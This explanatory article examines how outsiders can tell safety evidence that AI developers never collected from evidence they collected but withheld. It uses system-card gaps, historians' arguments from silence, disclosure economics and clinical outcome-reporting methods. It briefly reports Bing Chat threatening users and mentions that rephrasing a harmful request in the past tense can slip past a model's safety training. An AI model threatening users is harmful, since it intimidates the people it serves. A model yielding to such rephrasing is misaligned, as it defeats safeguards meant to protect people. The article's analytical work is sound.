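# How researchers detect safety evidence that was never collected

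## What it means for safety evidence to be missing

Safety evidence is the material people use to judge how dangerous a product is, such as test results, studies of users and accident records. The company that makes the product often produces much of it. When that company publishes nothing about some risk, outsiders have to work out whether nobody measured the risk or somebody measured it and didn't publish the result. A regulator can order a company to hand over an existing result, but if there is none, someone has to run the study, and by then the product may have changed.

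The release of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, shows the difficulty. xAI released it in July 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had committed to being open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. According to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*, a reprint of a Fortune story, xAI did not respond when reporters asked whether a card existed or would be published. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no details of the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and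 wondered publicly which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

Suppose a reader wanted to know about one particular risk at that moment, say whether Grok 4 would encourage a user's delusions. The missing card fitted at least six different situations inside xAI:

1. Nobody had thought of the question. This happens easily with AI models, because they fail in odd ways. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. Before anyone tried that, it is hard to imagine a test plan with a line for grammatical tense.
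2. Someone had considered the question and not studied it. OpenAI did this openly with the "pro" setting of GPT-5. It did not rerun its safety evaluations on that setting, on the grounds that the results for the ordinary version were strong proxies.
3. Nobody could study it with the methods, data or resources of the time. Sometimes the law is the obstacle. An experiment on how much a model helps people to make a biological weapon might breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.
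4. The company had collected data and not analysed them. A developer's stored conversations may hold plenty of examples of a harm that no one has searched for.
5. The company had results and had not published them. If Hendrycks was right, the dangerous-capability tests of Grok 4 were in this state.
6. The company had published results, and the reader had missed them or could not use them. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon runs to 14 pages and its separate safety report to 217, so anyone who opens only the card misses most of what Google released. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, worked through both and still found scores with no way to tell what they meant.

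Safety evidence is uncollected if no measurement took place, for whatever reason, and unreported if results exist inside the organisation but have not been made public. Data that nobody has analysed fit neither category neatly, because the measurement happened but there is still no result to publish. Distinguishing such data has some practical use, because an outsider who gained access to them could finish the work without running a new study.

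Outsiders usually can't tell a safety test that was run but not published from one that was never run. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them and found no safety disclosure at all for 813. Only nine models had results out at or before launch, so a check on launch day would have missed most of the 31. The counting rules were also strict. A general statement that a company had tested its model did not count, and, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. The firm warned that failing to find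 a result does not prove that no one ran a test. The count is a good measure of publication, but it can't show how many of the 813 models were untested, which could be anywhere from none to all of them.

### Undone science and unwanted knowledge

Sociologists of science call one kind of missing research "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, define it as areas of research that remain unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored although social movements or civil society organisations identify them as worth pursuing. Because the definition requires an outside group to have identified the gap, a question that nobody has thought of doesn't count, even if it later turns out to be important.

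Frickel and colleagues explain such gaps mostly by who funds research and sets its agenda. Research is expensive, and elites decide what public and private funders pay for, so the knowledge produced tends to suit the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They stress that this is only a tendency, since elites disagree among themselves, funders differ, and some projects need no outside funding. They also acknowledge that their four studies, three of them about environmental science and health, cannot settle whether the idea holds across scientific fields. Anyone who applies it to AI companies still has to show that the same mechanism operates there.

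Some research is never done because it isn't feasible, and feasibility depends a good deal on how the question is framed. Frickel and colleagues describe a dispute over industrial chlorine in which campaigners argued that testing tens of thousands of compounds one at a time was infeasible, and that regulators should judge them as a class.

Frickel and colleagues borrow a distinction between kinds of ignorance from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge is a known gap that people think is worth filling, while negative knowledge is a known gap that they think is not worth filling, or dangerous to fill. Gross's third term, nescience, refers to unknown unknowns, which make surprises possible. Whether a known gap is nonknowledge or negative knowledge depends on who is judging it, so it can be both at once. Frickel and colleagues point out that a social movement may regard a piece of undone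 science as nonknowledge while researchers and elites regard it as negative knowledge.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion looks like a case where people disagree about which safety evidence is worth collecting. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. Those critics see how well a model can change people's minds as a gap worth filling, while OpenAI has given the subject a lower priority, at least within that policy. OpenAI may still measure persuasion, since a company can run tests that its policy doesn't require.

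The danger of filling a gap in safety evidence can be a legitimate reason to leave it open. Bengio and colleagues describe information hazards (information that could do harm if shared) as a real constraint on research into biological and chemical weapons. A detailed account of where a model helps a weapon-maker most would be useful to both regulators and weapon-makers.

### Three claims that need different proof

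People who complain about missing safety evidence often combine three claims: that the evidence was not collected, that it could have been, and that someone chose not to collect it for a bad reason. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that an organisation never collected safety evidence is about what happened inside it, so public silence supports the claim only weakly. Better support comes from people who were there, internal records, or an admission like OpenAI's about the pro setting of GPT-5. A single true statement from someone in a position to know can also disprove the claim. If Hendrycks told the truth, then "xAI did no safety testing" was false, even if it was fair to complain that xAI had published nothing.

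Whether anyone could have collected a missing piece of evidence depends on the methods, costs and law at the time. Outsiders can sometimes settle this without access to the company, for instance by finding that another laboratory ran the same test on a similar model in the same period. A method invented in 2026 is irrelevant to a decision made in 2024. A test may also be easy to run but fail to measure the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for harmlessness. The study found that many of them mainly tracked a model's general capability, so a developer that skipped one may have missed little evidence about safety.

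Strategic non-collection means deciding not to measure something because the result might be unwelcome. To show that it caused a gap, an accuser needs evidence that somebody had the choice to measure, expected bad news, and decided against measuring for that reason. There are many other reasons not to run a study, including cost, a deadline, a treaty, or confidence in a proxy. Frickel and colleagues, drawing on earlier sociology, add that a field's theoretical commitments can lead its researchers to see a known gap as not worth studying, which may be a mistake but isn't concealment.

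The claim that evidence is missing for a bad reason depends on the other two claims, that the evidence was never collected and that someone could have collected it. Unless both are true, nobody chose to leave it uncollected. A company that stands to lose from a result has a reason to skip the test, but also a reason to run it privately and hide what it finds, so motive alone doesn't show whether the evidence is uncollected or unreported.

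### What AI developers publish, and what only they know

Most of what developers disclose about these questions appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card (some companies say "model card") accompanies a particular model. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the risks it will test for and the thresholds that require action. Bengio and colleagues describe the central device of these frameworks as an "if-then commitment". For example, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices make a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will add stronger security and monitoring.

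OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level of dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. OpenAI published a system card the same day and revised it six days later. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Earlier copies lack this clarification, which is a reason to note the date of any card before concluding that it omits something.

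Companies' safety frameworks also affect which risks go unmeasured. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, which covers an index the Future of Life Institute released in December 2025, reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public framework. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which tests a company meant to run.

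Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Almost no one else can afford to repeat the work, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Independent researchers can still collect some of the missing evidence by testing models that are on sale, but they cannot test models that a company keeps internal or earlier versions of the ones it sells.

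Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is also skewed by who produces it. They are responding to politicians and academics who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. They argue that disclosure is selective and that some harms are much easier to measure than others. For example, developers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements and train models not to make them, but subtler biases persist in the associations that a model makes. Industry is also closely involved in the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning. They conclude that limited evidence may be a reason to delay rules on what developers can do with their systems, but is a reason to adopt rules that make developers document their work.

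The paper is advocacy, and its examples support the general pattern better than they support conclusions about any single company. Its main case of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft never published a public report on the incident, which Casper and colleagues attribute to public relations. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether Microsoft's engineers investigated thoroughly and kept the findings private, or patched the product without a thorough investigation.

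Their point about legal risk makes it harder to sort cases into states. They argue that developers have an incentive to keep dangers out of writing unless the law requires documentation, and they quote published legal advice in which an engineer's email about a design flaw later implicates his company. An engineer who follows that advice may notice a danger and mention it to a colleague but record nothing. People at the company then know about the danger, but an inspector could find no record of it.

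Bengio and colleagues list the evidence gaps for each risk they cover, and these gaps are of different kinds. Chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones, which looks like a matter of priorities. Realistic experiments on manipulation raise ethical objections, so part of that gap may be impossible to close. Some results on biological and chemical risk exist, but their owners withhold them as too sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had jointly funded a study of how much AI helps novices with biological tasks, but had not reported results when the review was written. This gap is hard to classify because the study might have been unfinished, or its results might have been unanalysed or unreported.

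## What can be inferred when no study is published

To argue from silence is to treat the lack of a record of an event as evidence that it did not happen. Historians have long used and disputed such arguments, mostly about ancient texts. People who complain that a company never ran a safety test often argue the same way, inferring that there was no test because nobody can find a published result. The argument is strong only if a test would probably have left a public record and someone would probably have found it.

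### When a missing record counts as evidence

Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, summarises three conditions John Lange set out in 1966 for an argument from silence. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event. Its author must have meant to list every event of that kind. The event must also be one the author could not have overlooked. A system card that omits a test meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the developer meant the card to list every test it ran. Developers may leave tests out because of length, secrecy or embarrassment. According to Duncan, Lange thought even a good argument from silence was only suggestive, and wanted a historian and a logician to work out how to measure its strength.

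Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed in 2014 for judging how strongly a missing record suggests that an event never happened. Suppose the event happened. McGrew asks how likely an author was to notice it, how likely an author who noticed it was to write it down, and how likely the text was to survive and reach modern historians. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a rough chance that a record would be available today. If each is 0.9, a historian who starts at even odds and finds no record should become about 79% confident that the event never happened. If each is 0.67, the historian should be less than 60% confident. A company usually knows about its own safety studies, so most of the doubt is about whether it published them and whether outsiders found them.

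An argument from silence is weaker when it passes through two sources. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John because the later historian Eusebius does not report any mention of them by Papias. The argument works only if both men would have noticed the Gospels' standing and written about it, and if both texts would have reached their readers. Multiplying these six probabilities at 0.95 each takes a reader from even odds to about 79% confidence that Papias did not know the Gospels, but at 0.6 each the reader barely moves from even odds. Someone who learns about AI tests from a news story is in a similar position, because the company must have published the test and the journalist must have found it and thought it worth mentioning.

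Archaeologists rely on missing evidence more than historians do. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, explains this by the amount of durable rubbish that people leave wherever they settle. If people lived at a site for a generation, a careful excavation will probably turn up some of their pottery or tools. Wallach measures the strength of an unsuccessful search by how many times likelier it is at an empty site than at an inhabited one:

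$$R = \frac{1-\alpha q}{1-\alpha p}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the chance that a trace exists if people lived there, $q$ is the chance that a stray trace exists even if nobody did, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the search finds a trace that exists. A ratio of 1 means the search was uninformative. With $p = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, the ratio is about 4.6 for an excavation with an 80% chance of detection and about 1.2 for a walk across the surface with a 20% chance.

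For published safety studies, $\alpha$ can be high, since a patient reader can go through a company's website, cards and papers. But $p$, the chance that a study leaves a public trace, may be low. If a company publishes one in five of the studies it runs, even a perfect search has a ratio of only 1.25, about the same as a stroll across a field. The search also has to look in the right places. Wallach recalls that for years archaeologists found no human traces older than about 13,500 years at many sites in the Americas. Later finds at other sites strongly challenged the conclusion that nobody had been there earlier. Similarly, a result missing from a system card may be in a research paper published months later.

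Duncan's other example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a stable dog does not bark on the night of a theft, and Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that Holmes never checks whether the dog was asleep, or whether the thief had drugged or fed it. Similarly, before inferring anything from a company's silence, researchers would need to check whether it normally publishes the safety studies it runs.

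### A worked example with three possibilities

McGrew's method compares two possibilities, that the event happened and that it did not. With safety studies it helps to split the first, because a company may treat good and bad results differently. Leaving finer distinctions aside, a silent company may not have run the study, may have run it with a reassuring result, or may have run it with a worrying one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, handles all three together:

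$$P(H_i \mid S) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(S \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(S \mid H_j)}$$

$S$ is the silence and $H_i$ is one of the three possibilities. The prior, $P(H_i)$, is how likely that possibility seemed before anyone looked for a publication. $P(S \mid H_i)$ is how likely silence would be if that possibility were true. The result, $P(H_i \mid S)$, is the posterior, which is how likely the possibility is given the silence. The numbers in this table are invented.

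| What the company did | Prior | Chance of silence | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not run the study | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Ran it, with a reassuring result | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| Ran it, with a worrying result | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.725, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The silence raises the probability that there was no study from 0.50 to 0.69. It hardly changes the probability of a hidden worrying result, even though this company hides 80% of them, because a company with no study is even more likely to be silent. Most of the probability that the reassuring result loses therefore goes to there being no study.

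If a reliable witness says that the company did run the study, the first row drops out, and the chance that the result was worrying becomes 0.53 (0.120 divided by 0.225). Before the silence, the chance of a worrying result given that the company ran the study was 0.30. Readers can therefore infer something about the result from the silence, but they can infer most of it only after someone has established that a result exists.

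The conclusion depends heavily on the priors. If the test is cheap and nearly every developer runs it, a fair prior might be 0.10 for "not run", 0.63 for a reassuring result and 0.27 for a worrying one. With the same chances of non-publication as before, the posteriors are about 0.20, 0.37 and 0.43, so a hidden worrying result is the most likely explanation.

The chance of 1 in the first row is also an assumption. Companies sometimes admit that they skipped something, as OpenAI did with the pro setting of GPT-5. If the company in the table would admit to a skipped study 60% of the time, the chance that it says nothing falls to 0.4. The posteriors are then 0.47, 0.25 and 0.28, so silence makes it slightly less likely that the company ran no study.

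If a company never publishes anything about its safety work, silence has a probability of 1 in every row. Multiplying the priors by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the posteriors are also 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The company's silence is therefore no evidence about whether it ran the study. By contrast, silence from a company that publishes every study it runs would prove that there was no study.

Most companies publish some of their completed safety studies, but outsiders can't tell what share because they can't count the unpublished ones. SemiAnalysis, for example, found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese model releases. If the companies tested all 857, they published results for under 4% of them, and a developer's silence would raise the probability that it had run no test from 50% to only about 51%. If they tested only the 31, they published every time, and silence about any other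 model would prove that nobody had tested it. The count is compatible with both possibilities, so a reader needs evidence from outside the publication record to estimate how often companies withhold results.

Two careful people can disagree about what the absence of a published study means. Wallach reports that the philosopher Michael Strevens raised a similar objection about missing fossils. Strevens argued that an inference is less objective when its likelihood ratio depends on background assumptions that scientists assess differently.

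### When firms choose whether to publish

The chances of silence in the table were guesses. Economists have tried to derive them from what a firm gains by publishing. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a source often stays silent because what it would like its audience to believe conflicts with the need to be accurate. A company that would like to announce that its model passed a test but doesn't may be unable to say so truthfully, because the model failed or because there was no test.

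In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that such silence should not last. Suppose every firm has measured the harm its product does on a scale from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly, and can prove its score for free. If all the firms kept quiet, buyers would assume a harm of 50, so every firm with a lower score would do better to publish. Once those firms have published, the silent ones average 75, so the firms between 50 and 75 publish too. The average among the silent rises to 87.5, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain that in Grossman's model a silent group cannot last because its best members would always want to leave it.

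In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has lower lifetime costs. A buyer who knows that the salesman has charts for everything should wonder about the ones he didn't show. But this reasoning only works if the buyer knows that the other charts exist, the salesman can prove his figures at no cost, and the buyer understands them and acts on them.

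Unravelling often fails in practice, and why it fails is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. One possible reason is competition. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which can push firms into a price war. In such a market, silence would not be a reliable sign of a bad result.

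In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied information, such as earnings forecasts, that can move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. In Dye's model, investors do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

The market with harm scores from 0 to 100 can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a share $u$ of the firms has not measured anything, and buyers can't tell which ones. A firm that has measured will publish if its score is lower than the harm $x$ that buyers assume for silent firms. For the buyers to be right on average, $x$ must equal the true average among the silent, who are a mixture of untested firms (average 50) and tested firms with scores between $x$ and 100:

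$$x = \frac{50u + (1-u)\left(1-\frac{x}{100}\right)\frac{x+100}{2}}{u + (1-u)\left(1-\frac{x}{100}\right)}$$

The solution is $x = 100/(1+\sqrt{u})$, and the share of silent firms that have no result is $\sqrt{u}$. If half the firms are untested, buyers assume that a silent firm's harm is about 59, and about 71% of silent firms have nothing to publish. If only 1% are untested, the assumed harm rises to about 91, and only 10% of silent firms have nothing to publish. As $u$ approaches zero, the market unravels, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. The square root depends on the even spread of scores, but even with a different spread, a silent firm is more likely to have a bad result when testing is more common.

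Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, models investors who have some chance of finding out whether the firm has information. The higher that chance, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosing, so it publishes news it would otherwise have kept back. This makes it useful to establish that a safety study exists, even if nobody outside the firm can see the result.

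### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If a law makes firms publish whatever they know, a firm can still comply by not testing its product. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reach a result they call paradoxical: a seller will fail to test and disclose *only* if disclosure is mandatory. Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, a firm might as well test, because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this, so they assume that every firm has tested and treat silence as bad news, which pushes firms to disclose. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers have no reason to suspect a silent firm of hiding anything, so the firm can choose not to test.

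Polinsky and Shavell add a cost of testing. In their model, each firm makes a different product and does not know how harmful that product is. It can pay to find out exactly, and the cost varies from firm to firm. Buyers know how harm varies across products in general, but they can't see a particular firm's testing cost or tell whether it has tested. They suffer the harm themselves, so they will pay less for a product they think is dangerous.

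If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes when its result is better than what buyers assume about silent firms. Let $T$ be the share of firms that test and $F$ the share of tested firms whose results are good enough to publish. The probability that a silent firm has no result is then

$$q = \frac{1-T}{(1-T) + T(1-F)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again. The chance of silence is 1 for a firm that is untested or has a bad result, and 0 for a firm with a good result. Unlike in the earlier table, $T$ and $F$ result from the firms' own decisions, which depend on how buyers interpret silence.

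A simplified case shows why a duty to disclose changes those decisions. Suppose a firm's profit is 100 minus the harm that buyers expect, harm again runs evenly from 0 to 100, and half the firms have tested. Under the duty, a firm that tests earns 50 on average. A firm that doesn't test also earns 50, because buyers believe it has no result and assume average harm, so no firm would pay for the test. If disclosure is voluntary, an untested firm earns only about 41, because buyers suspect it may be hiding a bad result and assume a harm of 59. A firm that tests can publish a good result or withhold a bad one, and earns about 59 on average. The test is now worth about 17 to the firm, so firms that can run it for less will do so.

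In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing still has some value to a firm that must disclose the results, because knowing its product's harm helps it set a better price. But testing is always worth less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms do it. The possibility of having to publish a bad result deters some firms even when they have no private hint that their product is dangerous.

If a law requiring disclosure works perfectly, anyone who has a result must publish it, so a firm that has published no study did not test. The same law also makes firms less likely to test.

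Polinsky and Shavell find that society may be better off with or without a duty to disclose test results. Buyers make better decisions when firms can't hide bad results, but Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when each arrangement is better. Their argument is purely theoretical, so it includes no estimate of how many tests a real disclosure law has prevented. If firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, customers stop caring about the risk when they buy, and in the basic model it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory.

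A government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if regulators could control testing perfectly, but actual rules are narrow. US bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

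### Which assumptions fail for AI developers

None of these models is about AI. The unravelling argument assumes outsiders know that a developer has a result, and they usually don't, so Dye's model is a better starting point. Unravelling becomes more relevant when a developer's safety framework commits it to running a particular test before release. If the developer keeps that commitment, it has a result, so if none is published, that looks more like a choice.

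All of the models also assume that a firm can prove what it found. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a reputable independent body could attest to test results. Much of what AI developers publish is first-party reporting, and even a careful reader may not be able to interpret it, as thezvi found with some of the scores for Gemini 4 Argon. If outsiders can't check a good result, the developer gains less by publishing it. Developers with reassuring results then have less reason to publish, and those that don't are harder to distinguish from other developers that publish nothing.

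The assumption that buyers bear the harm is true for only some AI risks. Customers care whether a chatbot gives them bad medical advice. They may not care whether it helps a stranger break into someone else's computers, so a developer has little commercial reason to publish that result. Regulators and journalists may apply some pressure, but the models don't include them.

Publishing can itself cause harm. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, studies managers who disclose selectively because releasing some of their information could affect the firm's earnings. An AI developer may worry that details of its tests would help competitors. Publishing can also create information hazards, which have little to do with how buyers would react.

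In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm either learns the exact harm or learns nothing, whereas an AI developer can choose an easy test. *Test Design* describes the incentive to do so, concluding that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide. A developer may therefore have studied a risk without running the study that outsiders had in mind, so the question of whether it ran the study has no clear answer until someone specifies which study.

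The argument that a duty to disclose deters testing is weaker where developers need the results for their own work. In the basic model, a test's only benefit is its effect on prices and sales. AI developers also test to find and fix faults, and they would do some of that under any disclosure rule. A duty to disclose seems more likely to discourage studies that are expensive and of little use to engineers, such as following users for a year to see whether a chatbot harms them.

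Polinsky and Shavell also assume at first that all firms have the same expectations about their products. They note that if firms had different private beliefs, a decision not to test would suggest higher than average harm. AI developers often have such private beliefs, based on user complaints and informal experiments. Those that expect bad results have the most to lose from a test whose result they must publish, so a duty to publish could deter the studies that outsiders would most like to see.

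Finally, a duty has to be enforceable. Polinsky and Shavell assume the state has some chance of discovering whether a firm holds information, because it can compel testimony and documents. They also assume a private auditor cannot certify that a firm knows nothing, because the auditor lacks those powers. Even with subpoena power, an AI regulator would have to decide what counts as information. If the duty covers only finished results, a developer can comply by never searching its stored conversations for signs of harm.

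## How clinical researchers tell unmeasured outcomes from unreported ones

Medical researchers often have to decide whether an outcome missing from a trial report was ever measured, and they have a detailed procedure for doing so. The problem comes up in systematic reviews, in which reviewers gather all the trials of a treatment and, where possible, combine the results into one estimate (a meta-analysis). Suppose the reviewers want to know whether a drug keeps people out of hospital, and one trial's published report doesn't mention hospital admissions. The researchers who ran the trial may never have counted admissions, or they may have counted them, found no difference between the groups and left the result out.

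Leaving out a measured outcome because of its result is outcome reporting bias, and it makes treatments look better than they are. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* includes three studies in which the odds of full publication were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant results, which chance alone would seldom produce, as for other results.

Reviewers have more information than someone assessing a company that has published nothing. A trial report describes the methods and gives results for other outcomes, and reviewers can often write to the trialists.

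### The nine ORBIT categories

The Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials (ORBIT) project, led from the University of Liverpool, devised nine categories for trials that lack a usable result for an outcome. This table shortens the wording in *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018).

| Category | What the reviewers conclude | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | The trialists analysed the outcome but state only that the result was not significant | High |
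| B | They analysed it but state only that the result was significant | None |
| C | They analysed it but give too little data for a meta-analysis | Low |
| D | They analysed it and give no result | High |
| E | They measured it, and probably left out an analysis because the result was not significant | High |
| F | They measured it but probably did not analyse it | Low |
| G | They don't mention it, but probably measured and analysed it and left it out because the result was not significant | High |
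| H | They don't mention it and probably never measured it | Low |
| I | They clearly did not measure it | None |

In categories A to D a result exists, so anything missing was measured but not reported. In E and F the trialists have data they may not have analysed. For G and H the reviewers have to guess whether anyone measured the outcome, using the rest of the report and their knowledge of what doctors in that field normally record. Category I is the only one where they know the evidence was never collected.

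The risk ratings cover only the risk that trialists left out a result because it was not significant. Category I is therefore rated as no risk, even if the trialists chose not to measure an outcome because they feared the result. Anyone using the categories to look for strategic non-collection in an AI system card would have to ignore the ratings.

Harms need different ratings from benefits because trialists may want to hide a significant harm, so Kirkham and colleagues give harms a separate set of categories. They rate the risk of bias as high if trialists state that a harm was significant but give no figures, whereas the same statement about a benefit carries no risk. The harms categories also cover trials in which the trialists probably looked for a side effect and saw no cases.

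Missing results can hide a harm. In a review of the epilepsy drug topiramate, the published figures did not clearly show that it caused nausea and vomiting. Patients on the drug had these symptoms 1.5 times as often as other patients (a relative risk of 1.50), but the plausible range ran from 0.71 to 3.15. After a statistical correction for the missing results, the relative risk was 1.90, with a range of 1.08 to 3.59, which is a statistically significant harm. The correction relies on the reviewers' own risk ratings, so if they mistake an unmeasured outcome for a withheld one, the corrected figure will be wrong.

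### How an outcome matrix works

*Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2010) sets out a six-step procedure. Reviewers first check the trials excluded from the review, in case any were dropped only for not reporting the right outcome. They then look for gaps in the included trials. They list all the trials with gaps in an outcome matrix, a table with a row for each trial and a column for each outcome, including outcomes the review doesn't need. At least two people independently choose a category for each gap and then agree on one. The reviewers also ask the trialists what happened, preferably before choosing the categories. Finally, they calculate whether the missing results could overturn the review's conclusions.

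The extra columns are useful because trialists can't report some outcomes without having recorded others. For example, trialists who report how long patients stayed in hospital must know which patients were admitted. In the topiramate review, Kirkham and colleagues found that all 11 trials had a figure for patients whose seizures fell by at least half, but only six had a full figure for patients whose seizures stopped. Both figures come from the same seizure counts, so the other trialists must have had the data. Outcomes that are usually measured together, such as the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, provide a weaker clue.

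### A test on asthma trials

Dwan and colleagues tried the procedure on a review of magnesium, given into a vein or inhaled as a mist, for acute asthma. The review included 24 trials, and its two main outcomes were lung function and hospital admission. Ten trials, including two that the review had excluded, lacked one or both outcomes. Two clinicians and two statisticians classified the 12 gaps, four for lung function and eight for admission. Nine of the ten trial teams replied to questions about what they had measured.

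| What the trial team said | Lung function | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|
| Measured it and found no significant difference | 1 | 1 |
| Did not measure it | 2 | 2 |
| It did not apply, because every patient was in hospital | 0 | 3 |
| Gave an unclear answer | 0 | 1 |
| Did not reply | 1 | 1 |
| **Total gaps** | **4** | **8** |
| **Gaps the reviewers classified correctly** | **3** | **1** |

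For lung function, the reviewers were right in all three cases they could check. They couldn't check the fourth because the trial was known only from a short abstract and its authors never replied.

For hospital admission, the reviewers were right in one case out of eight. The eight include one team that did not reply and another that seems to have reported arrivals at the emergency room, a requirement for entering the trial. The other six teams gave a clear answer, and the reviewers had misjudged five of them. Two of those five had not measured admission and three had only patients who were in hospital anyway, so none had an admission result to withhold.

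One of these three trials had seemed especially suspicious because its authors reported length of hospital stay but not admission. As inferred from the matrix, they did know who had been admitted, but everyone had been, so there was no difference between the groups to report.

Dwan and colleagues think lung function was easier to predict because doctors measure it in ordinary practice. Some of the gaps also had a known reason, because peak flow, a common test, is difficult to do with children having an asthma attack. Hospital admission is more of a research measure, and some trialists avoid it because it depends on factors other than the treatment, such as the doctor's habits, the patient's insurance and conditions at home. Reviewers who don't know a field's practices well can easily mistake an unmeasured outcome for a hidden one.

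The replies also affected how far readers could trust the review. Based on three trials, it had found that intravenous magnesium cut children's risk of hospital admission by 31%. Another three trials, with half of all the children, reported no admission result. Two of those teams confirmed that they had not measured admissions, which left one trial that might have measured them without reporting the result. Allowing for one hidden result reduced the estimated benefit to 24%, which was only just statistically significant, and allowing for one more missing study would have made it non-significant.

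### How often reviewers guess correctly

The ORBIT team applied the categories on a much larger scale, to 283 reviews from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews of medical treatments. Kirkham and colleagues report that in 96 of the reviews (34%), the team suspected outcome reporting bias in at least one trial. Across the reviews, 712 trials lacked a full result for the review's main outcome. In 383 of these (54%), the trialists had not mentioned the outcome at all, so the team had to choose between G and H. Only 19 of the 712 trials (3%) had reports that made clear nobody had measured the outcome.

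The team then asked trialists what they had done, and could check its guesses for 55 trials in categories G and H. It had correctly identified 23 of the 25 measured outcomes and 23 of the 30 unmeasured ones. However, 19 of the 23 measured outcomes it identified came from trials where it expected there were no cases to report. In the other 11 trials in category G, the team suspected that trialists had measured the outcome and withheld the result, but in seven of them the trialists had never measured it.

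Three of the seven mistakes came from a single review about bone fractures. One short trial in that review reported that no patient had broken a bone, so the ORBIT team assumed that researchers in similar trials had also looked for fractures. Those researchers had measured only bone density. The team also twice assumed that an outcome had not been measured when it had. In one of these cases, researchers who reported pregnancies at 12 weeks had also followed them to birth but had not yet published the result.

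Category H was much more reliable. The trialists confirmed that they had not measured the outcome in 23 of 25 cases.

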